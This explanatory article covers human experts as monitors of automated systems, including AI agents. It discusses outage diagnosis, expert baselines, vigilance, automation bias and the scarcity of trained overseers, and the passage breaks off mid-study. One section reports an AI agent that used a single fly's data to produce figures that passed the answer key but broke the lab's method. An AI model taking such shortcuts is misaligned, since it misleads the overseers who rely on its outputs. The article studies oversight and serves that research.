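# Human experts as monitors of complex automated systems: scarcity, training cost and the limits of expert baselines

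## What monitoring an automated system involves

Monitoring an automated system means watching a system that runs by itself in order to detect faults, diagnose them and decide whether to intervene. Control-room operators, airline pilots and the engineers on call for a website all do this. More recently, so do software developers who hand work to AI agents, which are programs that use language models to plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. The overseer is the person who is responsible for watching the system and has some power to intervene. Software now does part of this work too. An automated oversight tool might flag suspicious entries in an agent's log, propose the cause of an outage or audit another model's behaviour.

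Few people can monitor a complex automated system well, and training them is slow. This makes it hard for builders of an oversight tool to tell whether it is good enough, because the natural test is to compare it with a skilled human, and there may be only a handful of suitable people, or one. What the comparison can establish depends on what the skilled person does, and a single large outage involves most of that work.

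### An outage from alert to repair

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between many websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. On 18 November 2025 much of that network began to return error pages. Cloudflare (2025) published a timed account the same day.

At 11:05 UTC engineers changed the access permissions of a database. A query ran against that database every five minutes to build a configuration file for the system that distinguishes bots from people, and it now returned duplicate rows. The file normally listed about 60 "features", the traits of web traffic that a machine-learning model uses to make predictions. The duplicates pushed the list past 200, the most that the software on Cloudflare's machines could load, and the software failed.

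An automated test detected the problem at 11:31. Engineers began investigating a minute later and opened an incident call at 11:35. The account gives two times for the first failures, 11:20 in its opening and 11:28 in its timeline, so detection took either eleven minutes or three.

Finding the cause took two more hours. Cloudflare was updating the database cluster gradually, so the file produced every five minutes was good or bad depending on which part of the cluster handled the query. The network kept recovering and failing again, which is very unusual for an internal error, and the team suspected an attack. The company's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, then went down by coincidence, making an attack seem more likely. Engineers also spent time on Workers KV, a storage service whose slow responses seemed to be causing the other failures but were a symptom. The team was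 not confident that the bot file was the trigger until 13:37. Engineers stopped the production of new files at 14:24 and had sent an old, good copy to the whole network by 14:30. Most traffic then flowed normally, though the last services did not recover until 17:06.

Detection is noticing that something is wrong, diagnosis is working out what and why, and intervention is acting on the system. In practice they overlap. At 13:05, half an hour before the team had settled on the cause, Cloudflare's engineers reduced the damage by routing two services around the current version of the failing software. The three tasks still require different abilities. A simple test detected the problem, but diagnosis needed system-specific knowledge, which covers one system's parts, history and normal behaviour. The engineers had to know that the file existed, that a query rebuilt it every five minutes, and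 that somebody had changed the permissions less than half an hour before the alarm. A tool that only detected the problem sooner would have saved a few minutes out of three hours.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise that action is necessary and the control to carry it out. A person with only one of these has responsibility without the means to prevent harm. The paper also distinguishes oversight by time scale. A radiologist who corrects one AI-written report is doing real-time oversight, while a designer who follows a model's performance over many cases and eventually retrains it is doing systemic oversight. Cloudflare's engineers did some of each when they replaced the file that afternoon and then started work on stricter checks for files that the company generates itself.

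### Scoring a tool against an expert

Suppose an AI agent produces 1,000 logs and 20 of them contain a real fault. The base rate, the share of all cases that are real faults, is 2 percent. A tool that flags 16 of the 20 faulty logs has a hit rate of 80 percent. If it also flags 49 of the 980 normal logs, its false alarm rate is 5 percent. Neither rate alone is enough to judge the tool. A tool that flags everything has a perfect hit rate, and when faults are rare, even a low false alarm rate can produce more false flags than true ones (here 49 against 16).

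Figures of 80 and 5 percent may not be good if a competent engineer would find 19 of the 20 faults. An expert baseline is the measured performance of one or more experts on the task used to test a tool. A baseline from one person is an n=1 baseline, even if that person judged all 1,000 logs.

One of the two jobs an expert can do in an evaluation of this kind is to compete with the tool by reading the same logs. The evaluator scores both against an answer key, the set of judgments that count as correct. The key comes from a source other than the expert, such as a list of faults that the evaluator planted. If the expert finds 14 of 20 planted faults and the tool finds more, the tool has beaten the expert on hits.

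When no faults have been planted in the logs, an expert's judgments can also serve as the answer key, deciding which logs count as faulty. The tool's score then measures its agreement with that expert, so the tool cannot outscore the expert. If it catches a fault that the expert overlooked, the evaluator records a false alarm. The same judgments cannot also serve as the human baseline on those cases, because the expert would be marked against their own answers and score 100 percent.

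### Why watching differs from doing

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) makes the classic case that an operator who can run a process by hand may still have trouble monitoring a machine that runs it. The paper is about chemical plants and similar processes, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge argues that a designer who thinks of human operators as unreliable will automate whatever can be automated, leaving the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody worked out how to automate. In particular, the operator must still check that the automatic system is working and, when it is not, take over or call someone more experienced.

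Taking over from an automated system requires skill at the controls, which fades without use. Bainbridge cites studies of operators who had to move a process to a new output level. Experienced operators made very few adjustments and the output rose smoothly, while with inexperienced operators it swung back and forth around the target. A formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time just watching may now perform like a beginner. The operator steps in when something has already gone wrong, so the process needs unusual handling and the operator ought to be more skilled than average.

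Diagnosis suffers in a similar way. People learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, and they can recall this knowledge quickly only if they use it often. They also need to know the plant's present state, which takes time to learn. Bainbridge observes that operators of manual plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator answering an alarm does not have that time. Bainbridge also reports a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on skills their operators had gained by controlling them manually, which later generations of operators would lack.

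Bainbridge argues that a person asked to check a computer's decisions has been given "an impossible task". A computer can make fully specified decisions faster than a person and take more variables into account, so no person can verify in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The overseer can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable, but the plant's owners may have installed the computer because human judgment was inadequate for those decisions.

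Operators can maintain their skills by taking manual control for a short period in each shift or by practising on a simulator, though both cost money. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommends that training for extreme situations teach general strategies rather than specific responses. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may therefore need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

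The paper is mostly reasoning, supported by a few studies and one or two anecdotes. Its claim about checking is too strong outside real-time control. Verifying a result sometimes takes much less work than producing it, and a reviewer with a day to read a log is better placed than an operator with two minutes to save a batch. The point about practice holds whether or not the monitor has to act quickly. The November 2025 outage was Cloudflare's worst since 2019, so its engineers would have had little recent experience with failures on that scale.

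### Fading attention and misplaced trust

Bainbridge took one premise from wartime research. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) recounts that observers on British aircraft were failing to notice German submarines on their radar screens, and that the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why. Mackworth built a laboratory imitation of the job, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface, one step per second. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, about once in a hundred moves, and participants had to report each skip. Some watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break in between.

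After the first half hour, participants missed more skips, and their performance stayed low for the rest of the watch. A break restored it fully. In one version, participants also waited for a telephone message. It came after an hour and urged them to try harder, and they then detected sharply more skips. In another version, a second display showed an aircraft about to enter a supposed danger zone, where participants should expect more signals, but this warning had no effect.

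*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter written with tank crews in mind, puts the fall in detection performance at about 10 percent after 30 minutes, with a more gradual decline afterwards. Bainbridge, citing Mackworth, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. A 10 percent fall is milder than that, but Mackworth's participants saw a signal every 100 seconds on average and knew exactly what it looked like. An overseer of an automated system may wait weeks for a fault that looks like nothing before it, and the same chapter reports that detection gets less accurate as signals become rarer.

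Researchers still disagree about what declines. A watcher may miss more signals because signals have become harder to tell from the background, or because the watcher has become more reluctant to report a doubtful one. Signal detection theory separates the two. Its measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the hit rate, F is the false alarm rate and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Someone who starts at 80 percent hits and 5 percent false alarms, and ends at 65 percent hits and 1.8 percent false alarms, has a d′ of about 2.5 both times. That person sees as well as before and has only become more cautious.

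In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) describe two experimental papers from 1963 that disagreed about why people detect fewer signals as a watch goes on. Broadbent and Gregory found that people grew more cautious, whereas Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a real loss of sensitivity. Some researchers tried to reconcile the results by proposing that sensitivity falls mainly when events come fast, but later work has challenged even that. Klein and Feltmate also take seriously the simpler possibility that people stop looking for stretches of the watch, which would lower both hits and false alarms. The dispute matters for measuring experts because a hit rate reported without a false alarm rate cannot distinguish an expert who has lost sensitivity from one who has grown more cautious, and either rate may depend on how long the expert had been monitoring.

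Even a fully alert overseer can have trouble taking control. When a system fails, people who have been watching it rather than operating it can respond slowly or badly, which human-factors researchers call out-of-the-loop performance loss. This happens partly because their skills have faded and partly because they don't know the system's current state. Because of this second problem, Gaube and colleagues make awareness of the situation a requirement for any safe handover from an AI system to a human.

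Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. Mosier and colleagues divided it into omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the automation did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person gives up a correct judgment because the automation suggested a wrong one. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) applies this division to AI agents that consult faulty tools.

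The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the other 40 wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. Expertise helped, but even the very experienced readers misrated most of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The suggestions did not come from a real AI product and the errors were frequent, so the numbers do not transfer directly to a clinic.

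The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions on an annotation task. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work or when they viewed AI more favourably. If an expert sees a tool's verdict before judging a case, an evaluator is therefore no longer measuring the expert alone.

### How people oversee AI agents

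Developers who delegate coding to an agent are in a position similar to that of Bainbridge's operators. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used such agents, in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers described four kinds of oversight. They set limits before the agent started, such as a list of things it must never delete, and they worked out a plan with it. They could watch it run, and they reviewed what it produced.

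Most developers never looked at the agent's reasoning while it worked, and the few who did skimmed it. Some noticed problems from crude signs, such as an unusually long run. The developers talked most about reviewing the code afterward, which they found hard because they had not written it. One spent a good while understanding a program just to change something like a font size. Each time the agent fixed a mistake, it might also have changed other things, so the developer had to review everything again.

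Developers monitoring coding agents often coped by taking shortcuts. Many treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Some skimmed summaries. They tended to trust the agent in unfamiliar territory. One developer, who shipped a feature in the programming language Go a month after first learning it, said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Practice varied a lot. Another developer read and approved every line because colleagues made decisions that relied on somebody knowing how the code worked.

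These are self-reports from well-equipped enthusiasts, and the tasks they delegated were small. The researchers suspect that live monitoring was so rare because short tasks finish before there is much to watch. The finding may not hold for agents that run for hours, because a developer who waits until the end to check the work could have far more to undo.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reports fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on routine analyses. The laboratory's team set tasks, ran the agents and then examined outputs and logs. It did not watch the agents continuously either. Passi worked on both studies, so they are not independent.

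One task used video of fruit flies taken while a small light went on and off. The agent had to average each fly's speed with the light on and with the light off, then average across the flies. Its figures fell within the team's tolerance, so anyone who checked only the output would have passed them. When the team went through the run, it found that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The run matched the answer key but did not meet the laboratory's standards, because a value is computed for each fly to preserve the variation between them.

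Reading a run that closely takes a lot of work. Passi and Singh mention another system in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. They also suspect, much as Bainbridge did, that reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because users grow complacent, but they give no measurements of this.

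Experts do find quicker checks than redoing the system's work. Ryo, the project's lead researcher, used one for a task in which an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so plots of two opposite leg tips' positions over time should rise and fall in opposite phase. If they do not, something earlier in the analysis has gone wrong. Ryo can see this in seconds, which makes the overseer's task much more feasible than it appeared in 1983.

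A subtler fault may not show up in the same plot. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between the two languages without adjusting the indices shifts every label by one video frame. The code runs without errors, and the legs on the plot still alternate. To catch the mistake, a reviewer has to know both conventions and suspect that the agent crossed from one to the other.

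## What makes someone an expert at monitoring

Monitoring expertise is the ability to detect, diagnose and respond to faults in a particular system, reliably and better than most people who might take the job. Reliability matters because a single good diagnosis can be luck. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, also count superior, reproducible performance as part of expertise, though they note that some researchers leave it out of the definition.

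By this definition, a credential, years of service, knowledge of the field and having built the system all make expertise more likely, but none of them guarantees it. The reference article *Expertise* gives the example of psychotherapy, where therapists with longer training and more experience do not get better outcomes.

Knowing a field is also different from knowing how to check a machine that works in it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student test answers. Participants often tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with other approaches, such as learning the AI's weaknesses and looking for points it had awarded unjustly. These are the participants' own impressions, but they suggest that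 grading experience doesn't automatically teach people to oversee a grader.

### When experience produces skill

Gary Klein studied fire commanders and other professionals whose quick judgments were good, while Daniel Kahneman ran experiments in which quick judgments went wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they explored their differences and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that experience produces skilled judgment only if the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues, which are observable signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. People also need prolonged practice, with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

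Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not say how. Researchers questioned them about specific cases and identified the cues, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Stock traders have no such cues to learn, because the price of a stock already reflects any public information that would predict its future price.

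People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he did not wash his hands, so he spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that earlier research had concentrated on the person and neglected the task. Shanteau found real expertise among test pilots, grain inspectors and livestock judges, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Experts did better when outcomes were predictable, experience was plentiful, feedback was good and what they were judging did not change. Shanteau put nurses, physicians and auditors in both groups. An auditor, for example, may be good with accounts receivable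 but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the rule. They add that confidence is a poor guide to the limits of a person's skill.

### What monitoring work teaches

Software offers reasonably valid cues. Li, Anderson and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* that many faults recur, such as a wrongly set resource limit, and that an engineer who has seen one before can check the likely cause directly. But the cues are noisy, because the same cause can produce different symptoms, similar incidents can have unrelated causes, and the component that shows the problem is often not the one at fault.

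Practice is harder to get. Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, take turns being on call. According to Google's *Being On-Call*, each incident takes six hours on average, including the follow-up work, so a 12-hour shift should have no more than two. To stay under that limit, the typical day should have none. Google warns that engineers who spend too long away from the running system become overconfident or underconfident and discover the gaps in their knowledge only during an incident.

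The feedback that monitors do get tells them more about their false alarms than about the faults they missed. Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 agent logs, 20 of them faulty, and flags 40, of which 10 are faulty. Somebody investigates those 40, and the monitor learns that 30 were false alarms. The 10 missed faults are among the 960 logs that nobody opens again. Every mistake the monitor knows about was a false alarm, so the obvious lesson is to flag less. This kind of experience could make a monitor more confident but worse at catching faults.

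This problem is less severe in software operations, where a missed fault often leads to an outage that everyone notices. An agent's faulty work may never be discovered, especially if its figures look acceptable, as they did in the fruit-fly analysis.

Even prompt feedback can mislead an engineer on call. Google describes an alert that goes off for the fourth time in a week, after an external system caused the first three. The engineer is tempted to blame the external system again. If that diagnosis is wrong but the service recovers by itself, the recovery will seem to confirm it.

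The cues also change with the software. Ilmo's *My notes on the SRE book* records Google's finding that roughly 70 percent of outages come from changes to a live system. Monitors therefore most often need to understand the newest part of the system, which they have had the least practice with.

### Rehearsing faults

Teams that see too few real faults could plant some for training. Whoever plants a fault knows the answer, so trainees can learn at once whether they were right. Kahneman and Klein's account of fire commanders supports this, since the commanders learned patterns from "both real and virtual experience", including fires they had only imagined or discussed with colleagues.

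Google's *Accelerating SREs to On-Call and Beyond* describes a role-playing game called the Wheel of Misfortune, ideally played weekly. A game master prepares a scenario, often from a past outage that newer staff never saw and older staff have forgotten. Two team members play the engineers on call. When told of an alert, they tell the group what they would check or change. The game master describes what their graphs would show and plays any other team they call for help. The pair have 30 to 60 minutes to find the cause.

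Some teams also hold reading clubs for postmortems, the written accounts of past outages. Newcomers receive copies of real alerts and watch the engineer on call deal with them. In some teams the two later swap roles, so the newcomer handles the alerts while the experienced engineer diagnoses each problem independently without touching the system.

Other exercises use real machines. Senior engineers break a copy of a service that carries no live traffic, and newcomers repair it. Once a quarter, the engineers responsible for Google Search gradually cripple a search cluster. They predict how the system will react and explain their reasoning before doing any damage, then compare their predictions with what happens. This is close to the feedback that Kahneman and Klein require.

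Rehearsal therefore helps a lot with teaching diagnosis, but much less with detection. The Wheel of Misfortune starts with an alert, so the players already know that something is wrong. They get no practice at deciding whether a slightly odd graph deserves attention. A team could plant faults among normal cases without warning, which would give people feedback on their misses too, but these would still be faults that somebody had thought of. Bainbridge saw the same limit in simulators. The search-cluster exercise partly avoids this limit, because the engineers plan the damage but not all of its consequences, and they regularly find new bugs.

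Rehearsals also go out of date as the system changes, although a game master can write a scenario about a feature that has not launched yet. Google accepts that hypothetical exercises never fully prepare an engineer for real outages. It sizes its teams so that everyone is on call at least once or twice a quarter.

### Tests for identifying an expert

Researchers who study professionals at work usually identify experts by asking the professionals' peers. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters who say that a fire would not have spread so far if a certain captain had been there. An on-call team can judge its members in a similar way, but colleagues are much less likely to see who overlooks faults than who repairs outages.

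Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested peer nomination at six workshops with 123 experts in fields such as medicine and ecology. After brief introductions, participants rated how well they and the others would do on factual questions in their field. Peer ratings closely matched self-ratings and tended to rise with years of experience. They were only weakly related to accuracy, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. Most were in the expected direction, however, and groups of 13 to 25 people are too small to rule out a moderate link. Still, an evaluator cannot assume that the most respected expert in a group is the most accurate.

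Giving candidates cases with known answers measures their performance more directly, through their hit rate and false alarm rate, but it requires a trustworthy answer key. Past outages often have one, though the people who know the system best may remember them. Fractionated expertise limits the test further, since someone good at finding configuration errors may be bad at noticing corrupted data.

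Researchers often identify experts by weaker criteria than performance. *Expert and competent non-expert visual cues during simulated diagnosis in intensive care* states that distinguishing expertise from experience requires a formal criterion, typically based on performance, but the study classified its 18 doctors by the seniority of their posts.

For cases without known answers, Weiss and Shanteau, in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003), proposed a measure that needs no answer key. An expert should respond differently to different cases and similarly to similar ones. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, or CWS, combines the two:

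CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

To calculate it, an evaluator has each person judge the same cases more than once. Discrimination is the mean square between cases, which measures how far apart a person's average ratings of different cases are. Inconsistency is the mean square within cases, which measures how much a person's ratings of the same case vary.

Suppose two engineers rate four logs from 0 (normal) to 10 (certainly faulty), and rate them again a month later.

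| Log | Engineer A, both readings | Engineer B, both readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 5 |
| 2 | 2, 3 | 6, 2 |
| 3 | 6, 5 | 3, 7 |
| 4 | 9, 9 | 8, 4 |

Engineer A's averages for the four logs are 1, 2.5, 5.5 and 9, and the overall average is 4.5. The squared distances of these averages from 4.5 add up to 37.5. Multiplying by two (the number of readings of each log) and dividing by three (one less than the number of logs) gives a discrimination of 25. The squared distances of the individual ratings from their own log's average add up to 1, and dividing by four gives an inconsistency of 0.25. A's CWS is therefore 25 / 0.25 = 100. The same calculation for B gives 3.33 / 8, or about 0.4, so B's ratings of the same log vary more than B's average ratings of different logs.

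B is not a reliable judge of these logs, but A may not be an expert either. A third engineer who always gave 10 minus A's rating, calling the faulty logs normal and the normal ones faulty, would also score 100. So would anyone who rated logs by an irrelevant feature, such as length, and happened to produce A's numbers. *Criteria for performance evaluation* (Weiss, Brennan and colleagues, 2009) therefore describes a high CWS as necessary but not sufficient for expertise.

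They also checked the CWS index on tasks with known answers. Rankings by CWS and by accuracy correlated at 0.46 among 20 students doing mental arithmetic and at 0.68 among 12 golfers putting at a target. The result closest to monitoring comes from earlier work they describe on simulated air traffic control, where CWS fell as the number of aircraft rose. CWS also kept improving with training after cruder measures, such as the number of accidents, had levelled off.

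CWS is therefore better for ruling people out than for choosing an expert. Lee (2012) notes that it also takes time, because people have to answer the same questions repeatedly. Reviewers who remember a log may repeat their earlier rating, which makes them look more consistent than they are.

### The author, the veteran and the newcomer

Someone who wrote a system has good reason to claim they understand it, even if they have never run it in production. *Mental maps for navigating software systems* recounts the computer scientist Peter Naur's view that programmers build a theory of their software as they work and can hardly write it down in a way that lets others recreate it. When a new fault has no instructions, this understanding may be the best guide available.

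However, most large systems have no single author. Surfing Complexity's *The demon of the gaps* (2026) explains that software engineers divide a system into components so that each of them needs to understand only one component and its connections to others. In Cloudflare's outage, someone who knew only the bot-detection software could have seen that its file was too long without having any reason to suspect a database permission. A component's author may also never have seen what normal traffic looks like. An interview published by Container Solutions describes a Google programme, Mission Control, in which developers can spend six months with an operations team and go on call. Before such experience, a developer may well be an expert at diagnosing one component but has not yet shown any skill at monitoring the whole system.

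Veterans of an earlier version of a system have had practice, but the system has since changed. Google warns that changes to a service can leave a team's operational knowledge "historic at best". Paul Cowan, a Google engineer, had been on call for part of Google Maps for more than five years when a newcomer asked to work out for herself how it functioned, while the team corrected her. Cowan thought the result was probably more correct and useful than the talk he would have given. This is only one anecdote, and explaining a system is different from fixing it during an outage. Veterans still know the parts that have not changed, and they have handled real outages. But old cues can feel just as convincing after they have stopped being valid, so veterans need a new test on the current version.

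An expert in the field who has never seen a particular system knows how such systems generally fail and how to investigate an unfamiliar one, but lacks knowledge specific to that system. Li and colleagues note that an investigator without this knowledge cannot tell which of many plausible causes to pursue first. Their experiment gives a rough idea of how much this knowledge helps. They built an AI operator that records what it learns from each incident, and tested it on 11 open-source applications. Its accumulated memory cut the time to resolve recurring faults by 52 percent. This result may not carry over to people or to new faults, because it comes from a machine handling faults related to ones it had already seen.

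Some of this knowledge can be passed on in writing. Li and colleagues cite Google's estimate that a good playbook, a set of instructions for handling known problems, makes repairs roughly three times as fast. A field expert who is new to the system may therefore do well on past faults with good notes, but is not yet an expert at monitoring it, because the notes don't cover new faults.

Even the engineers who run a system every day know only part of it. *Above the line below the line* quotes Woods' theorem: as a system becomes more complex, the accuracy of any one person's model of it falls rapidly. An engineer may be an expert on the storage layer but nearly a newcomer to the network.

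When a developer replaces the model underlying an AI agent, the people who oversee the agent may still know the work well but no longer know which mistakes it tends to make. A reviewer who learned to check the old model's unit conversions may keep checking them and overlook the new model's mistakes.

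## Why few people have this expertise

Nobody keeps count of the people who can monitor complex automated systems. The best figures are for reactor operators and air traffic controllers, two US occupations that require official certification. Controllers direct aircraft themselves, so they are not strictly monitors, but they also have to watch displays for long stretches and notice problems early. Software companies publish much less about how long their overseers take to train or how many give up.

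### Years of training

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses everyone who operates the controls of a US commercial reactor. According to the NRC's summary of the eligibility rules, candidates first need about 18 months of experience at a nuclear plant, or 27 months at another kind of power station. They then enter a training programme at the plant, which usually lasts 18 to 24 months, and take a written exam and a performance exam. Someone who starts at a nuclear plant therefore usually needs at least three years to qualify.

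About 95 percent of applicants for a reactor operator's licence passed in the 2016 fiscal year, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC also reports in *Examination Schedule and Results* that at least 70 percent of its written exams over ten years had no failures. But these figures cover only people whom a plant has trained and put forward, so they leave out anyone who dropped out earlier.

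Few people who apply to become air traffic controllers get through training. For *Air Traffic Control Workforce* (2025), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, tracked people who applied between 2017 and 2022 without previous experience. About 4 percent of them started at the Federal Aviation Administration's academy, and by 2024, 43 percent of those starters were neither controllers nor still in training. Out of 1,000 applicants, about 40 began training, and about 23 had become controllers or were still training in 2024. The whole process takes two to six years.

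Of the applicants invited to take the aptitude test, 62 percent never took it, and the FAA rejected 32 percent of those who did. Most of the early losses were therefore not due to a lack of ability, and the 4 percent figure makes the talent seem rarer than it is. The 43 percent loss is better evidence of how rare it is, because these people had already passed the test and the medical and security checks.

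Training has also become slower and less successful. In *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025), the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that 81 percent of the controllers hired in 2010 eventually qualified. Of those hired in 2019, 61 percent had qualified and another 7 percent were still in training. At the centres that handle high-altitude traffic, average training time rose from 3.1 to 4.3 years.

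Training capacity is hard to expand partly because experts have to do the teaching. The National Academies identify the shortage of former controllers willing to teach as the main constraint. Nearly all the training academy's instructors are past 56, the age at which controllers must normally stop directing traffic. Retired controllers can teach in classrooms and simulators, but they cannot supervise a trainee who is handling live traffic, partly because they no longer know the facility's current practice. Working controllers have to do that, and a facility that is short of controllers has the least time for it. Such a facility may even delay trainees' progress by assigning them to positions they have already mastered.

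The technicians who maintain the FAA's equipment do work that is closer to software operations. They take two years on average to go from new hire to certified, according to the FAA's *The Airway Transportation Systems Specialist Workforce Plan 2026*.

Software engineers probably go on call alone much sooner, often within months of joining a team. There is no official figure for comparison, because they need no licence and each employer decides when they are ready. Those months also understate how long the expertise takes to develop, since a newly hired engineer may have programmed for years and can usually wake a more experienced colleague for help. Engineers also need less skill to be put on call than to diagnose an unfamiliar outage.

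### Knowledge of one system

A reactor operator's licence is valid only at the facility where the operator trained and took the exam, as the NRC explains in its *Backgrounder on Reactor Operator Licensing*. The licence expires when the operator leaves the job, though experience at one reactor counts towards eligibility for training at another.

Air traffic controllers who change facilities have to qualify again. This takes about a year and a half on average, according to the National Academies, and some fail. In *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*, the FAA counted about 11,000 fully certified controllers in April 2026, and about 1,000 others who had been certified elsewhere and were retraining after a move. Roughly one in twelve of these controllers was therefore not fully qualified for their current post.

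Some of the skill does transfer. Of the experienced controllers the FAA hired between 2010 and 2018, mostly from the military, 81 percent had qualified by 2022. They nearly always went to airport towers and approach control, where only 55 percent of the academy graduates hired in 2019 succeeded. Experience may not account for the whole gap, because the groups were hired in different years and the experienced recruits had already passed one round of selection.

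An engineer who changes employers probably has more to relearn than an air traffic controller who changes airports, though nobody seems to have measured how much. Controllers at both airports follow the same national procedures, whereas two companies' software may have little in common beyond the operating system and a cloud provider.

The need for practice also limits how many experts one system can have. If one person is on call each week, Google's minimum of one or two shifts per quarter allows at most 13 people with one shift each, or six with two. If a company trained 30 people for the same rotation, most of them would get too little practice to stay good at it.

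### Experts whom outsiders cannot reach

An evaluator who needs an expert on a particular system usually has to ask the company that runs it. The system's logs may contain customers' data, unreleased code or descriptions of security weaknesses, so the company has good reason to restrict access to them. Its own engineers can read the logs, but they may have helped build the tool under evaluation, and their employer may want to sell it. An outside expert is more independent but knows less about the system.

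Even when researchers have no product to sell, whom they can reach affects who takes part in their studies. Most of the developers Dhanorkar et al. interviewed were their own colleagues at Microsoft, so most of that evidence came from one company.

Operators of some systems also need official clearance, which takes time and excludes people for reasons other than skill. The National Academies report that only about half of the candidates who score well enough on the FAA's aptitude test pass the agency's medical and security checks. FAA officials told GAO that financial problems and recent cannabis use are the most common reasons for failing the security check.

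Candidates who needed a further psychological evaluation waited more than two years on average. In August 2024 they made up about 1,200 of the 2,600 people in the hiring process. The FAA then added staff and simplified its reviews, and by June 2025 the group was down to about 1,000 out of 4,600. About 14 percent of applicants who had cleared every check turned down the final offer, some because they had found another job while they waited.

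### Competition for the same people

Those who do become experts can often find other work. Marler and Heler (2023), in *Factors Affecting Hiring and Retaining the Nuclear Workforce*, report that 4.1 percent of US nuclear plant operators left their jobs in 2020 and 7.0 percent in 2022. Among the plants' engineers, turnover rose from 6.9 to 12.8 percent. Makers of aircraft, batteries and computer chips want people with the same skills.

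Pay may not be the main reason they leave. Marler and Heler asked human resources managers covering two thirds of the operating reactors, and the top three reasons were management, career opportunities, and work-life balance or schedules. Plants tend to be far from cities, and staff have to take part in emergency response. But these are the managers' explanations, and an employee who leaves for a higher salary might well call that a career opportunity. The figures also stop in 2022, when resignations were unusually common across the US economy.

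Software companies often need the same engineers to monitor systems and to build them. Someone who understands a large system well enough to diagnose it can usually also build new parts of it, which many engineers prefer to reading alerts. Checking an agent's logs also leaves senior engineers less time to work on new products.

### Skills that fade or never form

Even people who stay in the job can lose the skill. Bainbridge predicted this in 1983 for operators who only watch. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) tested a similar idea with doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The tool highlights possible polyps on the video while the doctor examines the bowel. After its introduction, the doctors used it for some examinations but not others.

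The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the tool arrived and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

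This is worrying evidence, but it does not prove that the tool weakened the doctors' skill. The study was observational and compared different patients before and after. The centres also performed many more colonoscopies in the second period, so haste or fatigue could explain part of the fall. The detection rate also doesn't measure what share of patients with adenomas the doctors identified, because nobody knows how many they missed. If the effect is real, it appeared within three months in experts who were still doing some examinations unaided.

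Shen and Tamkin (2026), researchers working with the AI company Anthropic, tested whether people learn a new skill when AI helps them. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, they recruited 52 mostly junior programmers who used Python regularly but did not know the Trio library. All of them completed short coding tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without the assistant.

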